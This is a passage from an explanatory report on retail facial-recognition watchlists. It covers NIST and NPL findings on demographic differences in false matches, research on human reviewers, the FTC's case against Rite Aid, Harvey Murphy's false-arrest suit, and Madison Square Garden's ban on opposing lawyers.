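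Most of the well-known results come from one-to-one tests, in which software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women's rates were two to five times men's, and children and old people had higher rates than the middle-aged. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the differences depend heavily on the faces used in training.

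Misses, where the software fails to recognise someone it should, varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

The one-to-many tests are closer to what a shop does, and their results were more mixed. Grother and colleagues used only mugshots of people aged 20 to 40 and built balanced databases, such as one of 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women. At the same threshold, many algorithms produced roughly ten times as many false positives for Black women as for Black men, but for some algorithms from six developers, including NEC and Idemia, the differences between groups were too small to detect. These algorithms also had about the same false positive rate however long the list was, so the simple false-alert formula fails for them.

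Even in 2019, both sides could find support in the same study. Whether a system had a large demographic differential depended on its algorithm, and a one-to-one score could not show whether the differential would be large in a one-to-many search.

### Where NIST's figures stand now

Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of matches, with a false positive in one search per thousand. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its newest algorithm ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people. It also said it had cut errors by more than 40% in a year in a test using visa and border photographs.

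False positive rates still differ between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), last updated that December, describes a test that searches good application photographs against border photographs of about 350,000 people. The test divides people into eight groups by sex and region of birth. In one highlighted result, East Asian women had about 200 times the false positive rate of East European women, and West African women about 19 times. In another, the rate was no more than three times that of East European women.

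These ratios partly reflect the make-up of the list, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If people are falsely matched only with others in their own group, adjusting for group size cuts the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio of 19 to about 50, so both are still very large.

NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for unlisted East European women produce a false positive. A rate 200 times higher would be about 40%. A shop with a thousand names on its list would have a far lower rate, because its list is much shorter than NIST's, but an owner who calibrates a system on one group and uses it on another could still get many more false positives than expected.

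Age can widen the gap further. NIST reports that one algorithm, using a single threshold for one-to-one comparisons, wrongly matched about one in 72 pairs of different women over 65 from Nigeria. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about one pair in 16,000.

NIST now says that leading algorithms are very accurate but that their error rates generally differ across demographic groups. Some developers have reduced these differences since 2019. A buyer who chooses well can therefore get a much fairer system than one who doesn't, and the gap between their two systems is probably larger than the improvement in the average product.

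### One threshold, two groups

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these false positives can occur even with pristine photos, because the software scores different people's faces as similar. An algorithm trained on few faces from a group may learn too little to tell its members apart, which leads to higher similarity scores for pairs of strangers from that group. Nearly all systems compare every score with one fixed threshold, so more of those pairs exceed it.

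The effect can be large even when the affected group is a minority on the list. Suppose that a shop has 800 men and 200 women on its list, and that the software never confuses a man with a woman. At the shop's threshold, it wrongly matches one in 10 million pairs of men and one in 100,000 pairs of women. These are the rates in a worked example by NIST, applied here to a shorter list. If 2,500 unlisted men and 2,500 unlisted women visit in a day, the formula gives these results:

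| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 200 | 800 |
| False match rate per comparison | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of a false alert per visit | 1 in 500 | 1 in 12,500 |
| False alerts per day | 5 | 0.2 |

The shop still gets about five false alerts a day, as in the earlier example with one rate for everybody, but 96% of them now involve women. A manager who looked only at the daily total would see no difference between the two systems.

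If the shop raised its threshold until the women's false positive rate fell to one in 10 million, their false alerts would drop from five a day to one every 20 days. The higher threshold would probably add more misses for listed men than for listed women, since the group with fewer false positives at a fixed threshold tends to have more misses. NIST nonetheless recommends setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate.

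To use a separate threshold for each group, the system would first have to decide which group a visitor belonged to, and the products tested in *Gender Shades* did badly at that kind of task. A shop that deliberately applied different thresholds by sex or ethnicity might also face a discrimination claim.

### Tests of British police systems

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards, has tested systems much closer to a camera at a door. In 2023 it tested NEC's NeoFace software, which London's Metropolitan Police use to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* gives the results by threshold:

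| Match threshold | False positives |
|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None, with a watchlist of 178,000 people |
| 0.60 to 0.62 | Eight, with no statistically significant difference between groups |
| 0.56 and 0.58 | More, affecting significantly more Black subjects than Asian or white ones |

A system with no detectable bias and one with a clear bias differed by a few hundredths on the scale. The middle row has only eight errors, too few to reveal a difference between groups unless it is very large. But a system that makes so few errors harms few people in any group.

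Computer Weekly reports that at a setting NPL considered suitable, the software would falsely match one person in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 faces, or one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. Both rates equal one false match per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 names and 5,000 visitors a day would have a false alert about every 12 days, far fewer than the five a day in the earlier example. This is the best available evidence that a face watchlist can work with few false alerts.

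NPL later got much worse results from a different police system, which British police can use to compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reported in December that the government had acknowledged higher error rates for those groups on some settings. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate at a lower setting was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, nearly 140 times the rate for white subjects. The number of false positives for Black women was particularly high.

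The police chose the setting deliberately. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Those false positive rates come from investigative searches and do not apply to searches at a shop door, but the incentive may. An owner who worries more about missing thieves than about insulting customers also has a reason to lower the threshold.

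The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" in independent tests, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, had learned of the bias in the national police database only the week before it responded publicly. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. A regulator that can miss a bias of this size in a national police database would have even more trouble spotting one in a chain of convenience stores.

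### What changes in a shop

A shop often compares two poor pictures, a CCTV still from the original incident and another frame from the entrance. The 2019 NIST study used no surveillance video, and NIST's current demographic test compares good photographs with medium-quality ones. In reply to critics, NIST points out that large differences in false positives can occur without bad photographs, and that bad photographs may widen or narrow those differences depending on the algorithm.

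*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, published in November 2026, tested seven openly available systems on real faces. The group with the highest false match rate had 2.8 to 3.6 times the rate of the lowest with ordinary photographs, and 3.2 to 3.9 times with CCTV-quality images. One other system had a ratio of 8.7 between Indian and white faces. These gaps are much smaller than the largest NIST found, perhaps because they compare whole ethnic groups, not subdivided by sex and age.

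Poor pictures therefore slightly widened the gap in those seven systems, but did not create it. The worst case may be when both pictures being compared are poor, as in a shop. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) cites a paper on this situation by Pangelinan, King and Bowyer, whose title includes the phrase "decreasing accuracy and increasing demographic disparities".

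Poor lighting and camera angles can make the software miss someone who is on the list. A camera may underexpose dark skin, for example, or capture a tall person's face from an awkward angle. In a shop, a miss benefits the listed person. Some groups could have more misses because of bad lighting and more false alerts because of the algorithm, and a single accuracy figure would not show either problem.

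A shop's list is usually far shorter than NIST's, but who is on it still affects accuracy. NIST notes that one-to-many search magnifies a difference in error rates between groups when the affected group is both on the list and among the people searched. Two branches of a chain could therefore use the same software at the same threshold and have very different numbers of false alerts.

The supplier often sets the threshold. NIST warns that a developer may have calibrated it on people who differ from those the customer will scan, and recommends testing the system where it will operate. A small shop is unlikely to have the staff or enough test faces to do that properly, but it can change the threshold without any expertise.

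### People who check the matches

Businesses often answer concerns about false alerts by saying that a person checks every match. People are quite good at recognising friends and relatives but much worse with strangers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average person's error rate at 10% to 30% when judging whether two pictures show the same unfamiliar face. Individuals range from those who make almost no mistakes to those who barely do better than chance.

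Experience does not necessarily make people better at checking face-recognition matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of similar faces that software had picked from a passport database and asked them to find the right one. Students made errors on more than half the searches for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Choosing from a list is harder than comparing two pictures, so a shop manager with a single alert should make fewer errors. But the result gives reason to doubt that a short training course makes a shop worker an expert.

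The most relevant experiment used pairs of strangers whom commercial software had confused. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people 12 pairs of faces each, nine of which were of different people. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that the software matched only at looser thresholds (false match rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000) and 21% of those it matched at stricter thresholds (between one in 100,000 and one in a million). The stricter thresholds let through only very similar faces, which people also found harder to tell apart.

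Moving from the looser setting to the stricter one would still cut the number of strangers wrongly accused by a factor of about 40, because false matches fall about a hundredfold while the share that reviewers accept rises only about two and a half times. The finding is therefore no reason for a shop to loosen its threshold. But it does suggest that the software and the human check are not independent safeguards, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied.

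Reviewers also failed to recognise a third of the true matches. The shop in the earlier example had about 5 false alerts and 1.8 true ones a day. If its staff performed like these reviewers, they would accept about one false alert and 1.2 true ones a day. The check would remove four-fifths of the false alerts, but nearly half of the people staff approached would still be misidentified.

A second checker helps, but two people looking at the same pair of lookalikes tend to make the same mistake. If their mistakes were independent, two people who each accepted 21% of false matches would both accept only about 4%. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* describes earlier work in which pairs of people did better than individuals, but by less than independence would predict. Foodstuffs North Island's rule that two trained staff must agree is still better than requiring only one.

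Edakoth and colleagues hid the software's answer from their reviewers, but shop staff always see it, because an alert means the software has matched two faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested the effect of seeing such an answer in three experiments. They labelled pairs of faces on a screen as the same person or different people, with some labels wrong. Accuracy fell on the wrongly labelled pairs in all three.

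People may not notice that the software is influencing them. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, reviewers who saw masked faces became less accurate and relied more on the algorithm's answer, but were just as confident as before. A shop worker looking at a blurred picture of someone in a hood may be in a similar position. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that software can both help and mislead reviewers. It helps most when it is right, but a false alert is by definition an error.

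Checking a match in a shop is harder than in these experiments in some ways and easier in others. Edakoth's reviewers had clear frontal portraits and no time limit, while a manager may have a poor image and a customer who is about to leave. But the manager can also look at the person's height, build and tattoos, and may know the person by sight. Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment with shop workers and real alerts, so the 21% is only a rough guide.

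### The industry's reply

Suppliers and their trade groups argue that critics keep citing bad or outdated algorithms. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, said of the 2019 NIST data that differences in the best algorithms were "vanishingly small". The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes the same point and adds that undetectable differences would be impossible if bias were inherent in the technology. IDEMIA Public Security says that NIST's newest results put it in the top tier for fairness in false positives.

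This reply is right about what the technology can do. NIST found algorithms with no detectable differential, and in NPL's test a working live system set to higher thresholds produced very few false alerts of any kind. That evidence contradicts the claim that all face recognition is unavoidably biased by a factor of 100.

A good NIST result is much weaker as a defence of any particular shop. Developers send prototypes to NIST, and Grother and colleagues noted that these may not be available as finished products. A shop may also run a version that is several years old, and NIST lists the continued use of "legacy" algorithms as a risk. To rely on a good NIST result, a customer would need to know the shop's algorithm, version, threshold and picture quality, but shops seldom tell customers any of this.

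No large retailer appears to report false alerts by sex, age or ethnicity, data that would show whether errors in stores affect some groups more than others. Facewatch's accuracy figure of 99.98% is a single average. The New Zealand trial's count of 534 unconfirmed alerts is more informative, but it does not show whether the alerts were spread evenly across groups of customers.

Even a willing retailer could not easily work out these rates from its own records. It would need to know the ethnicity of the people who set off false alerts and of all the visitors who did not. A well-run system deletes those visitors' images within seconds, and keeping the information would create a new privacy problem. A laboratory can avoid this problem by testing the system on faces whose details it already knows. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports NPL's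 later test of a second police supplier's system, which reused the method and images from its NEC test so that police can compare the two products. Retail suppliers could pay for the same test and publish the results at the thresholds their customers use.

The public mostly learns about errors in stores when an accused customer complains or a regulator investigates. Federal regulators, not Rite Aid or its suppliers, alleged that the company's system had higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the allegation.

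## Rite Aid and the Federal Trade Commission, 2012–2026

The most detailed public evidence about false alerts in American stores comes from a complaint that the FTC (2023) filed in December against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition to keep what it called "persons of interest" out of its stores. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them, but many of the FTC's figures are based on Rite Aid's own alert records and internal documents.

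The FTC said in its press release that Rite Aid used the system in "hundreds of stores". Rite Aid, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, called it a pilot in a limited number of stores, though it ran for eight years. At one point just over 130 stores were a majority of the locations using it, which suggests a total below about 280.

### How people got on the list

Security staff enrolled people they believed had committed or attempted a crime in a store, along with some people the police had asked shops to look out for. Rite Aid trained the staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept the pictures indefinitely, whereas Foodstuffs North Island removes an offender from its list after two years at most.

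The pictures Rite Aid enrolled came from CCTV, the face-recognition cameras and employees' phones. Some employees photographed a driving licence or an image on a video monitor. Rite Aid's written standards called for even lighting, both ears visible, no glasses and a neutral expression, but staff regularly enrolled faces that were badly lit, turned away or partly covered. Rite Aid's first supplier had warned that an entry without a good photograph was "not useful". One employee told a supplier that most of the enrolled images from the face-recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

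Rite Aid could hardly have met its own image standard while also pushing for enrolments. A shop can't control whether a fleeing shoplifter wears a hat or faces the camera, so enforcing the standard would have made the list much shorter.

### What staff saw and did

When a similarity score exceeded the threshold, which Rite Aid chose in consultation with its suppliers, the system sent an alert to employees' work phones. The alert generally showed the two pictures and an instruction, but not the score, so staff could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

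Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". Staff were supposed to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Other instructions were to observe the person and offer customer service, to escort a pharmacy patient to the counter, or to call 911 about someone potentially violent.

Staff were to "identify" a customer by calling out the name in the entry before asking the person to leave. By July 2020 most entries had no name. Staff nonetheless recorded thousands of times when they had asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry. Even when an alert instructed them only to observe or provide customer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing.

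Company policy called for one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid rarely checked that employees had received it. The training materials covered how to use the app and add entries, but barely covered false alerts, if at all. Rite Aid never taught anyone how to compare two faces. In one case the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees later described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. This pair was easy to tell apart, unlike the lookalikes used in the experiments on human checking, so staff had probably acted without really looking at the pictures.

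Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. Customers ordered out of a store therefore had little chance of learning that software had flagged them, or of asking someone to check the match.

### One picture, 900 alerts

Rite Aid had no reliable count of its false alerts. Between December 2019 and July 2020 its staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts, although they still recorded thousands of false ones. The FTC found further alerts that were probably false by looking at where they occurred. The groups in this table may overlap:

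| Alerts | Number | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| For a single entry, over five days | More than 900 | More than 130 stores across the country |
| For entries from distant stores, December 2019 to July 2020 | More than 5,000 | More than 100 miles from the store that made the entry |
| For the same entry in distant places within a short time, December 2019 to July 2020 | More than 2,000 | Too far apart for one person to have plausibly caused them |
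| For a single entry from a store in the Bronx, May to July 2020 | More than 1,000 | Over 99% in or near Los Angeles |

The system evidently compared customers with entries from stores thousands of miles away. With 30,000 names on a list and a false match rate of one in a million, each unlisted visitor would have about a 3% chance of setting off an alert. The entries from distant stores would add almost nothing but false alerts, and Rite Aid's employees complained about false alerts from those entries.

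Bad pictures made the false-alert problem worse. The simple false-alert formula treats every entry as equally likely to match a stranger, but the Bronx entry alone produced nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts over those weeks. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of that entry's alerts and marked all of those "Bad Match", yet the entry stayed active. In another case, an executive told the supplier that a picture uploaded earlier that day had already caused "dozens of false alerts". The entry for that picture carried an instruction to contact the police.

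The Bronx figures also imply more than 20,000 alerts across the chain in at most eleven weeks, or roughly one per store per day. In the New Zealand trial, each supermarket averaged about one alert every three days.

### Which neighbourhoods had the cameras

About 80% of Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest ethnic group. The other 20% made up about 60% of the stores with face recognition, so a store outside those areas was about six times as likely to have it as a store inside them.

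Rite Aid gave priority to what it called "urban" areas and to stores along public transport routes. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to consider how this would affect minority customers, not that it had chosen stores by race. This choice of stores would have exposed Black, Asian and Latino customers to more false alerts even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

The evidence on accuracy is less direct. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts in white areas. So were alerts for entries with typically female names. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. The FTC alleged in its press release that false-positive rates were higher in Black and Asian communities. That is a reasonable inference and fits the laboratory results, but nobody had measured the rates. Poorer lighting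 or older cameras in those stores could also have lowered the scores.

### Why the FTC called the system unfair

No federal statute dealt specifically with face recognition in shops, so the FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. To establish that a practice is unfair, the agency must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

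To show injury, the FTC described how staff responded to false alerts. They followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, made them leave without their medicines and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because her daughter was so distraught. In a 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC had said that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough to make a practice unfair, which may be why it also stressed searches, blocked purchases and the risk of wrongful arrest.

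The next part of the test is whether customers could reasonably have avoided the harm. The strongest evidence that they could not is Rite Aid's secrecy, because customers who didn't know about the system couldn't choose another pharmacy to avoid it. A sign at the door would have weakened the FTC's case on this point, but only slightly for patients with no other pharmacy nearby.

The FTC defined the unfair practice as using face recognition without reasonable steps to prevent harm from false alerts, not as using it in a shop at all. To argue that the benefits outweighed the harm, Rite Aid therefore could not simply point to the thefts its system had prevented, although keeping thieves out is useful to a shop and its staff. It would have had to show a benefit from leaving out the precautions, and the main one was the money it saved. The FTC dealt with the comparison of harm and benefits in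 one sentence and gave no figures.

The complaint therefore covers testing, training and monitoring at length. Rite Aid did not ask its first supplier for any test results, even though the contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It did not measure false alerts during the initial trial, and an internal presentation recommending expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When it changed suppliers, it again asked for no evidence of accuracy.

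Rite Aid did not do the tests that could have kept a poor system out of its stores. Staff without proper training accused people because of false alerts, and without monitoring, the same bad entries kept producing more false alerts. Most of the precautions were cheap, and deleting the Bronx picture would have cost Rite Aid almost nothing.

The theory is limited because the FTC tied the injury to false matches. That excludes a lawyer whom an arena correctly recognises, and it would also exclude Byron Long, the B&M customer in Cardiff, who was correctly matched to a mistaken entry on the list. The three-part test does not mention errors, so the FTC could in principle argue that barring someone for a bad reason is also unfair. It would then have to show that the ban itself caused substantial injury, which would be much harder because owners ordinarily have the right to turn people away.

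The FTC also had an advantage because Rite Aid, unlike most retailers, was already subject to a 2010 FTC order on data security. A second count accused Rite Aid of violating that order by failing to vet companies that handled customers' personal information.

### What the order required

The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its stores or on its websites. Within 45 days of the order taking effect, the company had to delete the pictures and videos from its system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms" derived from them. If the order had covered only the pictures and videos, software trained on customers' faces could have stayed in use. Rite Aid also had to tell any outside company that had received the material to delete it. This requirement did not cover government bodies, so a police force could keep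 a picture that Rite Aid had sent it.

After the ban, Rite Aid could have used face recognition again only under strict conditions, which also applied to other biometric security systems, such as those that recognise a voice or a walk:

- It had to test the system before use and every year afterwards, in conditions like those in its stores, and measure whether error rates differed by race, sex, age or disability.
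- It had to train staff every year to judge alerts, including how people's own biases and trust in automation can mislead them.
- It had to record whether each alert was wrong and what staff did about it.
- It had to review the list at least monthly and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong alerts.
- It had to have a reasonable basis for each entry.
- It could not use the system without sound scientific evidence that its alerts were likely to be accurate, and had to stop if it could not promptly remove a risk of substantial harm.

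Rite Aid would have had to recruit consenting participants for the tests, so it could have measured how error rates differed between demographic groups without keeping its customers' face data. The monthly review would have removed the Bronx picture within weeks if staff had recorded the bad matches.

Rite Aid would also have had to tell everyone it enrolled, in writing, why they were enrolled, how long it would keep their data and how to complain. They could have asked for a copy of the picture. If staff acted on an alert in a way that could harm a customer, they would have had to give the customer another notice stating when and where the alert occurred and what they had done. The company would have had seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to investigate and say whether the alert had been wrong.

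These rules go further than the complaint, because an explanation of the incident would let someone challenge a false accusation as well as a false match. But Rite Aid could omit the notice if safety concerns or the nature of the incident made notice impossible. If most entries still had no name, the company would not have known whom to write to and might have claimed that exception for much of its list. The order also left Rite Aid to investigate complaints against itself and did not define a reasonable basis for an entry.

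### No compensation, and then no company

The settlement did not compensate the customers. The FTC had asked the court only for an injunction and other appropriate relief. The Supreme Court had held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the agency used for such suits does not allow it to recover money for consumers. Rite Aid had also filed for bankruptcy two months before the suit, so customers would have had to compete with its other creditors.

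People already on the list did not get notice, because the notice rules applied only to a future system. Rite Aid had to delete the old one. Deletion protected those people from further alerts, but it may also have destroyed records that could have helped some of them prove that staff had wrongly accused them.

Rite Aid stopped using face recognition in 2020, before the FTC issued its order. The company said that it stopped before the FTC's investigation began. The FTC alleged that it stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent. If the FTC is right, the prospect of press coverage led Rite Aid to stop, and the order made it harder to start again.

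The FTC announced that its five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition would take effect only after the bankruptcy court and the federal district court had approved the order. Rite Aid came out of bankruptcy in 2024, filed again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. Even if the ban had started on the day of the announcement, the chain would have spent less than two years under it. Rite Aid closed before it could use face recognition under the order's conditions, so nobody knows whether a large retailer could meet them or would find it cheaper to do without a watchlist.

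The order bound only Rite Aid and businesses under its control, but it could still influence other companies. In its advice to businesses, the FTC used the case to show why companies need to test, assess and monitor such systems. Another retailer that ignored the advice would face consequences only if the FTC chose to bring a new case.

### The FTC since Rite Aid

The FTC does not appear to have brought another case against a retailer over a face watchlist. The closest is its December 2024 action against IntelliVision, a supplier that had advertised its face-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that this advertising was deceptive because the company lacked the evidence to support it. The case did not concern any shop's treatment of its customers.

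The FTC is still interested in how shops use personal data. In August, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’* (Hong, 2026) reported on a proposal to warn companies that they may break the law if they use personal data to set prices without disclosing it. A similar disclosure duty for face recognition would have ended Rite Aid's secrecy, but it would not have prevented the false alerts.

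*Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*, by Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, explained how the FTC would apply its existing powers to biometric technology. The agency adopted the statement on 18 May 2023, according to Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies*. The ACLU took the statement to mean that a business could break the law by failing to assess and reduce the harm from biometrics. Seven months after adopting it, the FTC made that argument against Rite Aid.

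The FTC's biometric statement was still on its website in January 2026, but all three commissioners who had issued it were no longer on the commission. By September the commission consisted entirely of Republican appointees, and it voted unanimously to withdraw a different statement from the same era, on health apps. Its reasons, quoted in CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*, included a White House policy against "unnecessary use of subregulatory guidance". The biometric statement is the same type of guidance, so the FTC could withdraw it on similar grounds, but it does not appear to have done so.

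Withdrawing the biometric policy statement would not change the law, because policy statements are not binding and Section 5 would still apply to a shop that acted as Rite Aid did. But unlike the health-app policy, the biometric policy has no binding regulation behind it. Without it, a retailer would have to work out what the FTC expects from only the general wording of the statute and a settlement with a defunct pharmacy chain.

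### Harvey Murphy's suit against Macy's and Sunglass Hut

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so an injured customer cannot sue under it. Outside Illinois, which sets fixed damages for scanning, someone harmed by a false match usually has to rely on older, more general claims, such as false imprisonment or negligence.

Harvey Murphy brought such a suit in Texas. In January 2022 two armed men robbed a Sunglass Hut store in Houston. Murphy was in Sacramento at the time, about 2,000 miles away, according to Law & Crime's *Facial recognition technology causes man's false arrest for Sunglass Hut, Macy's robberies*. An employee of EssilorLuxottica, which owns Sunglass Hut, contacted Macy's, a retail partner. According to a summary of a Washington Post report by NCJA, an association of US criminal justice agencies, Macy's had a system that compared faces in surveillance footage with its own database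 of shoplifters. A Macy's representative told the police that the company had found evidence that Murphy robbed both stores.

The police arrested Murphy, who says that three men beat and raped him in the Harris County Jail. Prison Legal News' *Texas Detainee Raped in Jail Sues Macy's for False Facial-ID Match* dates the attack to October 2022 and reports that the jail released him soon afterwards, once prosecutors had verified his alibi. The prosecutors dropped the charges.

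In January 2024 he sued Macy's and EssilorLuxottica for at least $10 million. Androvett's *Man Sues Sunglass Hut, Macy’s over False Imprisonment, Sexual Assault*, a press release for his side, blames "faulty AI" for the arrest. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by December 2026, so the suit has not established whether a retailer must pay for this kind of mistake.

Murphy's case involved a search of recorded footage after a crime rather than an alert at a shop door, but it shows how much harm a private watchlist can do when a business passes a match to the police. According to Biometric Update's *Latest false arrest involving facial recognition in US sure to fuel backlash*, Murphy's lawyer had to infer that face recognition was involved. To win, Murphy would probably need the retailers' own records of the search. He would also have to answer the argument that the police,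 not the shops, decided to arrest him.

People who sue the police over false matches have had mixed results. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a claim by a woman named Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested after a face-recognition search led them to put her photograph in a line-up. The judge called the arrest troubling but found that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, Michigan Public reports. The robbery victim had picked her out, which gave the officer evidence besides the software. In Louisiana, a sheriff's office paid $200,000 to settle a suit by a man named Reid, according to Biometric Update. Reid could sue for a violation of his constitutional rights, which people generally cannot do when the defendant is a shop.

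Texas law may be another obstacle for Murphy. In *Walgreens v. McKenzie*, an employee mistook a Houston shopper for a thief and reported her to the police. The officer watched the surveillance video and saw that she was not the thief. She sued Walgreens, and in May 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed the case under a state law meant to protect free speech, Legal Newsline reports. The case did not involve face recognition, but Murphy's claim also depends on what a shop told the police. When that law applies, the plaintiff must produce clear and specific evidence early, usually before the defendant has to hand over its documents. This would be especially difficult for a customer who blames a face match, because the retailer and its supplier hold the pictures, the match score and the record of who checked them.

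## The Madison Square Garden ban on opposing lawyers, 2022–2026

In June 2022 Madison Square Garden Entertainment, the company that runs the New York arena, began barring lawyers from its venues if their firms were suing it. The lawyers who later complained were people the company meant to keep out, so fewer false alerts would not have helped them. They needed a law that limited either an owner's reasons for refusing entry or the use of face recognition, and New York's laws on both were weak.

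### How the ban worked

A report by the New York State Bar Association, NYSBA (2023), includes the company's July 2022 internal memo on the policy. The company reserved the right to exclude lawyers who represented its opponents "and other attorneys at their law firms", and to refuse to sell them tickets. The memo listed five venues: Madison Square Garden, the Hulu Theater inside it, Radio City Music Hall, the Beacon Theatre and the Chicago Theatre. The written policy therefore also applied in Illinois, where the company reportedly does not use face recognition.

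The company's legal department was to decide case by case whether to impose the ban. It would then tell the opposing lawyers and their firms' managing partners in writing that the venues would not admit any attorney from those firms. A lawyer who had already bought tickets could get a refund for the whole party, or for one seat if the others still wanted to go. According to Malone, the ban on a firm lasted until its lawsuit was over.

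In January 2023 the state attorney general's office cited reports that the policy affected about 90 firms and thousands of lawyers. The company's software could recognise the lawyers from the portraits on their firms' websites. These portraits probably made much better watchlist entries than a shop's CCTV stills of shoplifters, because they are usually well lit, face the camera and have the name underneath.

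Alan Greenberg, a Manhattan lawyer, was looking forward to a Jerry Seinfeld show at the Beacon Theatre when the company told him that he and his colleagues were no longer welcome. His firm represented a man whom another fan had punched at a Rangers ice hockey game. West Side Rag (2023) reported that Greenberg found the ban laughable because it would be so hard to enforce, until he learned that the company used face recognition.

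Larry Hutcher had held season tickets for the Knicks, the basketball team that plays at the Garden, for 45 seasons. The company revoked them nine days after he sued it on behalf of 24 ticket resellers, according to *The Power of Exclusion*, an article on a New York University law journal's website. The company's letter also barred every other lawyer at his firm, Davidoff Hutcher & Citron.

The best-known case is Kelly Conlon's. On the weekend after Thanksgiving in 2022, she went with her daughter's Girl Scout troop to the Christmas show at Radio City. Guards identified her by name and law firm, showed her she was on an "attorney exclusion list" and refused to let her in, although she had a ticket. She waited outside in the rain while the others watched the show. Her firm, Davis, Saperstein & Solomon, was suing one of the company's restaurants. Conlon had no part in the suit, according to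 *Madison Square Garden Owner Facing Class Action*, a summary of a later complaint against the company.

The company replied that it had notified her firm of the ban twice that autumn. It told firms in advance that their lawyers were barred and why, which is more than most shops do for suspected thieves.

### The company's reasons

The memo gave three reasons for the policy. Opposing lawyers might talk to the company's employees, which legal ethics rules restrict. They might bypass discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence, by collecting evidence at the venues. They might otherwise harm the company's position in the litigation.

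These concerns have some merit, but they justify, at most, a ban on the few lawyers working on each case. A lawyer whose client fell down a staircase at the Garden would want to inspect it, and an usher might say something careless about it. But the memo covered only attorneys, so a lawyer who wanted to question ushers could send an investigator. Conlon probably could not have gathered evidence about a restaurant at a Christmas show.

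James Dolan, who controls the company, was blunter in public, telling the lawyers suing him, "Please don't come" (Morris, 2023, *Madison Square Garden owner James Dolan stands by his decision*).

Critics thought the ban was meant to discourage lawsuits. Barring the whole firm makes this more effective, because a partner who accepts a modest injury claim may get dozens of colleagues barred from Knicks games, and some of them will object. The New York State Bar Association warned that other companies could copy the method. A ban by an airline or a hospital system would harm lawyers much more than a ban from an entertainment venue.

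It is unclear whether the ban deterred anyone from suing the company. The plaintiffs in a class action against it asserted that for many lawyers a suit was "simply not worth it". Nobody appears to have identified a firm that turned down a client for this reason, though such a firm would be unlikely to say so publicly.

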